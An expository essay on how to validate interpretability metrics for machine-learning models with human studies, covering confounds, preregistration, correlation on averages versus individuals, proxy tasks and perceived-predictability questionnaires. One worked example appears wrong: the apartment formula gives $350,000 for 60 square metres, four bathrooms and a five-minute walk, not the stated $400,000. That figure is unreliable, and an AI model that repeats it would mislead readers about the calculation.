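Suppose an analyst invents a complexity metric and finds that people make larger simulation errors on models with higher scores. Those models probably also have more features and fill more of the screen, and they may differ in accuracy, so one of these differences could be causing the larger errors. To validate the metric, she needs models in which it varies independently of these other factors, and she has to test it on models she did not use to develop it.

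### Choosing the models

Some of the models should have the same number of features but different scores. For example, 3x₁ + x₂ − 2 and sin(√(3x₁ + x₂)) both use two features, but a metric that penalizes nested functions scores them very differently. The researcher should show every model in the same format, or each model in every format.

The models should also be about equally accurate. People who know about apartments tend to guess the real price, which is close to an accurate model's output. An accurate model can therefore look easy to simulate even if participants have learned nothing about it.

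Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2026) separated complexity from predictability in *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms*. Each of their 1,250 participants saw a feed of political posts ordered by one of 25 algorithms, with no description of the algorithm, and then predicted which of two new posts it would rank higher. The team preregistered the prediction that people would do best if the idea behind the ranking came easily to mind, formed a single coherent concept, and meant the same to the person as to the algorithm. People were right 85% of the time for algorithms that met all three conditions and 54% of the time for the others.

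The predictable algorithms included a deep learning model that ranked posts by toxicity, but not an algorithm that only calculated what share of the punctuation was commas, presumably because few people think of looking at commas. A feature count would wrongly rate the comma algorithm as the more predictable of the two. But participants had to work out the rule for themselves, and the comma rule would probably have been easy to apply if they had been shown it. A validation study should therefore analyse models that participants can see separately from models that are hidden from them.

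A researcher can also set the metric to chosen levels and keep everything else fixed. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, but they varied the correctness of explanations rather than a property of models. Their 200 participants saw curves with a highlighted region and predicted whether an AI would put each curve in class A or class B. The class depended on whether one short stretch of the curve contained a peak or a valley. Correctness was the share of the highlighted region that covered this stretch, and each group saw only one level of it.

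| Correctness of the highlighting | Right predictions |
|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% |
| 85% | 62.5% |
| 70% | 54.4% |
| 55% | 52.5% |

The last step made little difference because people were already close to the 50% they would get by guessing. If a study had included only the two lowest levels, correctness would have appeared not to matter.

Baer and colleagues also decided in advance that a loss of less than 10 percentage points would be too small to matter. They could rule out a larger loss when comparing 70% with 55% correctness, but when comparing 100% with 85%, they could neither detect a loss nor rule out a large one. Without this margin, they would have reported both comparisons as "no significant difference". They suggest using the same approach for other metrics, including sparsity.

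### Crossing degrees of freedom with display length

The same approach could test whether degrees of freedom are related to how hard a formula is to read. The design below uses 20 orthonormal features and pure-noise outcomes, as in the earlier comparison of 20-term and one-term formulas.

| Degrees of freedom | Three-term formula | 20-term formula |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Least squares on three features chosen in advance | Ridge regression with λ = 5.67 |
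| About 10 | Least squares on the best three of 20 features | Ridge regression with λ = 1 |

People should do better with the formulas in the top row if degrees of freedom track difficulty, and with the three-term formulas if display length does. The most informative comparison is between the three-term formula with about 10 degrees of freedom and the 20-term formula with 3, because the two metrics rank their difficulty in opposite orders.

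The researcher should score people by how much they improve on a constant guess. On the same data, the outputs of the λ = 1 ridge regression vary 3.3 times as much as the other's, so raw simulation error would make the λ = 1 formula look harder to simulate, even though both formulas require the same arithmetic.

With that correction, degrees of freedom will probably make little difference among formulas of the same length, since readers can't see a formula's degrees of freedom by looking at it. The researcher should run each procedure on many datasets and show people a sample of the results, so that the comparison doesn't depend on one fitted formula. With real outcomes, she would have to estimate the degrees of freedom by perturbation.

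### Predictions, new models and the feature count

The researcher should state the expected order of the models before collecting data. Three models have only six possible orders, so a useless metric has a one in six chance of getting the order right. With six models, that chance falls to one in 720.

A metric is more useful when it comes with a reason why people should find high-scoring models hard to understand. *Unpacking Interpretability* (2026) proposes three metrics for solutions to packing problems, each based on a particular mental process. One measures how far a solution departs from the obvious greedy way of packing, and another measures how disordered the display is. If people struggle with solutions that score high on one metric but not on another, the difference suggests why. The paper does not claim that the three metrics cover everything that matters.

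The test should include whole families of models that the researcher didn't use to develop the metric. If she tuned it on linear formulas, she should try it on trees and additive models fitted to new datasets. If it fails there, it may still be useful for linear formulas, but she should limit her claim to them.

A new metric also has to improve on counting features. Suppose that, across a set of models, average simulation error correlates at 0.70 with the feature count and 0.75 with the new metric, and that the two measures correlate at 0.90 with each other. Alone, the feature count explains 49% of the variance in error and the metric explains 56%. Together they explain 57%, so adding the metric to the feature count explains only 8 percentage points more. With 20 models, a gain of that size would not be statistically significant (p ≈ 0.10). Recruiting more people would make each model's average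 more precise but would not increase the number of models.

### Agreement with averages and with individuals

Researchers often compare a metric with average ratings, as Kruschel and colleagues did when they found that the number of kinks explained 86.4% of the variance in perceived effort. Averaging removes most of the disagreement between people, which makes the metric look better.

Suppose the models' true average ratings have a variance of 1, and individual ratings of the same model have a variance of 3 around its average. A metric explains 90% of the variance between models, and 12 people rate each one. Then

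R² on averages = 0.9 ÷ (1 + 3/12) = 0.72

R² on individual answers = 0.9 ÷ (1 + 3) = 0.225

With 100 raters per model, the figure for average ratings would rise to 0.87 and the figure for individual answers would stay the same, though the metric would be no better. Even a perfect metric could reach only 0.8 on averages of 12 ratings and 0.25 on individual answers.

Someone choosing a formula for thousands of readers needs the figure for the average reader, while someone who wants to know whether one colleague will understand a formula needs the figure for individual readers. A paper should report both, along with the number of raters.

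### Different proxies, different winners

There may be no single metric that tracks understanding, because the four sources of difficulty that Räz lists trade off against one another. An additive model rules out interactions but allows curves of almost any shape, while MARS allows interactions but builds them from straight pieces, so each is simpler than the other in one respect. MARS also involves a trade-off between two kinds of simplicity, using few variables and using few splits, and Räz points out that no theory determines the right balance.

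*Human-in-the-Loop Interpretability Prior* (Lage, Ross and colleagues, 2018), which used people's response times to choose a model, found some signs of the same problem. For each of several datasets, the researchers trained hundreds of decision trees with accuracy above a set threshold and ranked them by four proxies: number of nodes, number of features used, average path length, and average number of different features on a path. The best tree by one proxy sometimes ranked far down the list by another.

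Next, the researchers replaced the proxies with people. Participants worked out a tree's answer for eight cases, and the tree's score was a time limit minus their average response time. If the limit were 60 seconds and people took 20 on average, the score would be 40. The score served as a Bayesian prior, a preference among models that the program combined with how well each one fit the data. After each quiz, the program used the scores so far to estimate those of similar trees and chose the next tree to test. This let the researchers search the whole collection with ten quizzes.

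Response times fell as the search went on. The search found trees with few nodes and short paths for data on poisonous mushrooms, and trees with few features for census data on incomes. A researcher who had picked one of these proxies in advance might have chosen well for one dataset and badly for the other.

The evidence is weak, though, because only nine people took part in the mushroom experiment and seven in the income experiment, all of them machine-learning researchers, and the differences were not statistically significant. The score also doesn't depend on whether answers are right, so a tree that made people give up quickly would score well, although in practice accuracy stayed above 85%. In an earlier attempt on Mechanical Turk, people took 31.6 seconds on a tree with medium-length paths and 30.9 on one with long paths, with standard errors of two to three seconds, so telling such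 trees apart would have required far more participants.

### Whether predicting a model means understanding it

All these tests treat correct predictions as a sign of understanding, but people can predict correctly without understanding the model. A property valuer can guess a price model's output from knowledge of the market. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* describes a similar problem with language models, which can bypass an explanation. Someone who has seen twenty priced apartments can interpolate between them, and someone with a calculator can do the sum without noticing that one bathroom is worth as much as 7.5 square metres. The tests can also miss understanding, because a person who has never calculated a price, and so might fail a test of exact outputs, may still know that the prediction falls as the walk gets longer.

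Two of the experiments above found people who could predict without knowing the rule. In Baer and colleagues' study, 23 of the 51 people with fully correct highlighting got at least 16 of 20 predictions right. Only 12 of those 23 named the peaks and valleys that decided the class, while nine named something else and two reported no pattern. Some of the other 11 may have understood more than they could put into words, since the curves were abstract.

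In Popowski and colleagues' study, 8% of participants got at least 80% of their predictions right but described the algorithm wrongly or only vaguely. Many people who saw posts ranked by likes thought that retweets or views mattered too. They still predicted well because posts with many likes tend to have many retweets and views. Similarly, someone who thinks a price model uses the number of rooms, when it actually uses floor area, will usually predict its output well but will get it wrong for a large apartment with one room.

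Räz considers knowing what a model predicts necessary but not sufficient for understanding it. Räz borrows two tests from the philosophy of science to judge whether someone grasps a model. The first is whether the person can manipulate the model and infer what would happen if something changed. The second is whether they can anticipate its qualitative consequences without calculating. Someone with a calculator and a 20-term formula could pass the first test but fail the second.

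Researchers can answer much of the objection by adding tasks where the shortcuts fail. The examples use the apartment formula, which adds $4,000 per square metre and $30,000 per bathroom and subtracts $2,000 for each minute's walk.

| Task | Example | Shortcut that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar input | What is the prediction for 60 square metres, four bathrooms and a five-minute walk? ($400,000) | Guessing the market price |
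| Counterfactual question | Which adds more, a second bathroom or 8 more square metres? (The floor area, by $2,000) | Knowing only the usual range of prices |
| Transfer | If the analyst raises the floor-area coefficient to $5,000, how much does the prediction for 60 square metres rise? ($60,000) | Remembering earlier outputs |
| Error detection | For which apartments will the formula's price be far too high? (Small ones with many bathrooms) | Calculating without thinking about what the formula means |

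None of these tasks is enough alone. People can answer the first three correctly with a calculator, so some questions should ask only for a direction or a rough comparison, with no time to calculate. Error detection also requires knowledge of apartments, so failing at it does not prove that someone misunderstands the formula. In the New York experiments, people who could see the coefficients were often worse at correcting the model's worst mistake.

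The ranking of displays can also reverse from one task to another. In Abdul and colleagues' experiment on additive models, the display that people read fastest led to the largest errors on counterfactual questions. A metric that predicts reading time could therefore be valid for that but misleading about how well people answer counterfactual questions. Researchers who regard understanding as a set of abilities can accept this and validate a metric for each ability separately. No list of tasks will satisfy those who think understanding is more than that, but they would still need some way to tell who has it.

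### Predicting the AI and using it

People may also behave differently when they make a real decision instead of predicting the AI's. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, compared the two tasks using photographs of meals. They call predicting the AI's decision a "proxy task" because it replaces the real decision.

In one experiment, 183 people predicted whether an AI would judge a meal's fat content to be above a certain percentage. In another, 102 people made that judgment themselves, most of them with the AI's recommendation and an explanation. The explanation was either a set of similar meals or a list of the ingredients the AI had recognized.

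| Outcome | Similar meals | List of ingredients |
|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions of the AI's decision | 64% | 64% |
| Correct judgments when the AI's recommendation was wrong | 63% | 48% |
| Preferred by people predicting the AI | 62% | 38% |
| Preferred by people making the judgment | 37% | 63% |

Results from the prediction task did not suggest that one explanation would help people catch the AI's errors more often. Buçinca and colleagues think this is because the task forces everyone to study the explanation, while people making their own decisions can skip it and accept the recommendation. A small follow-up is consistent with this. Eleven people made the real judgments while thinking aloud, which presumably made them pay attention, and eight of them preferred the explanation that used similar meals, as most people had in the prediction task.

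The team repeated both experiments and got the same main results, but the comparison covers only two kinds of explanation, and their wording differed slightly between the tasks. The comparison shows that a prediction study can miss a difference that matters in use, but it doesn't show that this usually happens. For a price formula that valuers will use at work, the researcher should follow the prediction study with a test of their valuations.

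### Feeling able to predict

Asking people how predictable a model seems would take much less effort than testing how well they can predict it. *Perceived System Predictability* (Schuff, Adel and Vu, July 2026) presents a questionnaire for this purpose. People rate their agreement with six statements, such as "I can tell which responses the system will likely give", from 1 to 7, and the score is the average. In a first study of 200 people, the scores differed as expected between fictional systems designed to be more or less predictable.

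The second study, also of 200 people, used a real program that adds up the scores of the words in a restaurant review and classifies the review as positive if the total is above zero. Participants saw 20 of its decisions, predicted its decisions on new reviews and then filled in the questionnaire. The correlation between how well participants felt they could predict the program and how well they actually predicted it was 0.05.

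In a more flexible analysis, which allowed for curved relationships and adjusted for trust and other factors, people with higher scores did predict somewhat better (p = 0.01). In the reverse analysis, which predicted scores from correctness, the link was not significant (p = 0.14). Schuff and colleagues conclude that perceived predictability predicts correctness but not the other way round. The difference between the two results doesn't justify that conclusion, because the analyses used the other ratings differently. The results are compatible with a weak link between perceived predictability and correctness.

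People rated the program higher on the questionnaire when they saw its word scores as highlighted text rather than bar charts, but they predicted its decisions no better. Adding random noise to the program made their predictions worse without lowering their ratings. An analyst who validated a metric against this questionnaire could therefore be measuring the appeal of the display.

### A checklist for claims about interpretability metrics

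Anyone reading a claim that a metric measures interpretability can ask:

1. Which task does the claim cover? "People predict the output more accurately" is testable, and "more interpretable" is not.
2. Did people do that task with this type of model?
3. Did the study separate the metric from the number of features, the display and the model's accuracy?
4. Did the researchers state the expected order of the models before collecting data?
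5. Does the metric work on datasets and model families that they did not use to develop it?
6. How much does it add to a simple feature count?
7. Does the reported agreement describe averages or individual answers, and how many people rated each model?
8. Could participants have answered well without looking at the model?
9. If the model is meant to support decisions, did anyone test the decisions?

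Billa and colleagues describe counts of nonzero coefficients and tree nodes as "quantifiable bounds on the cognitive effort" of understanding a model. But their benchmark had no participants, so evidence for this claim has to come from other studies. For linear models, the New York experiments support the coefficient count, but only for predicting the output of a visible formula and only for two features compared with eight. The node count has less support, because Slack and colleagues' results for trees concern the length of the path, not the number of nodes.
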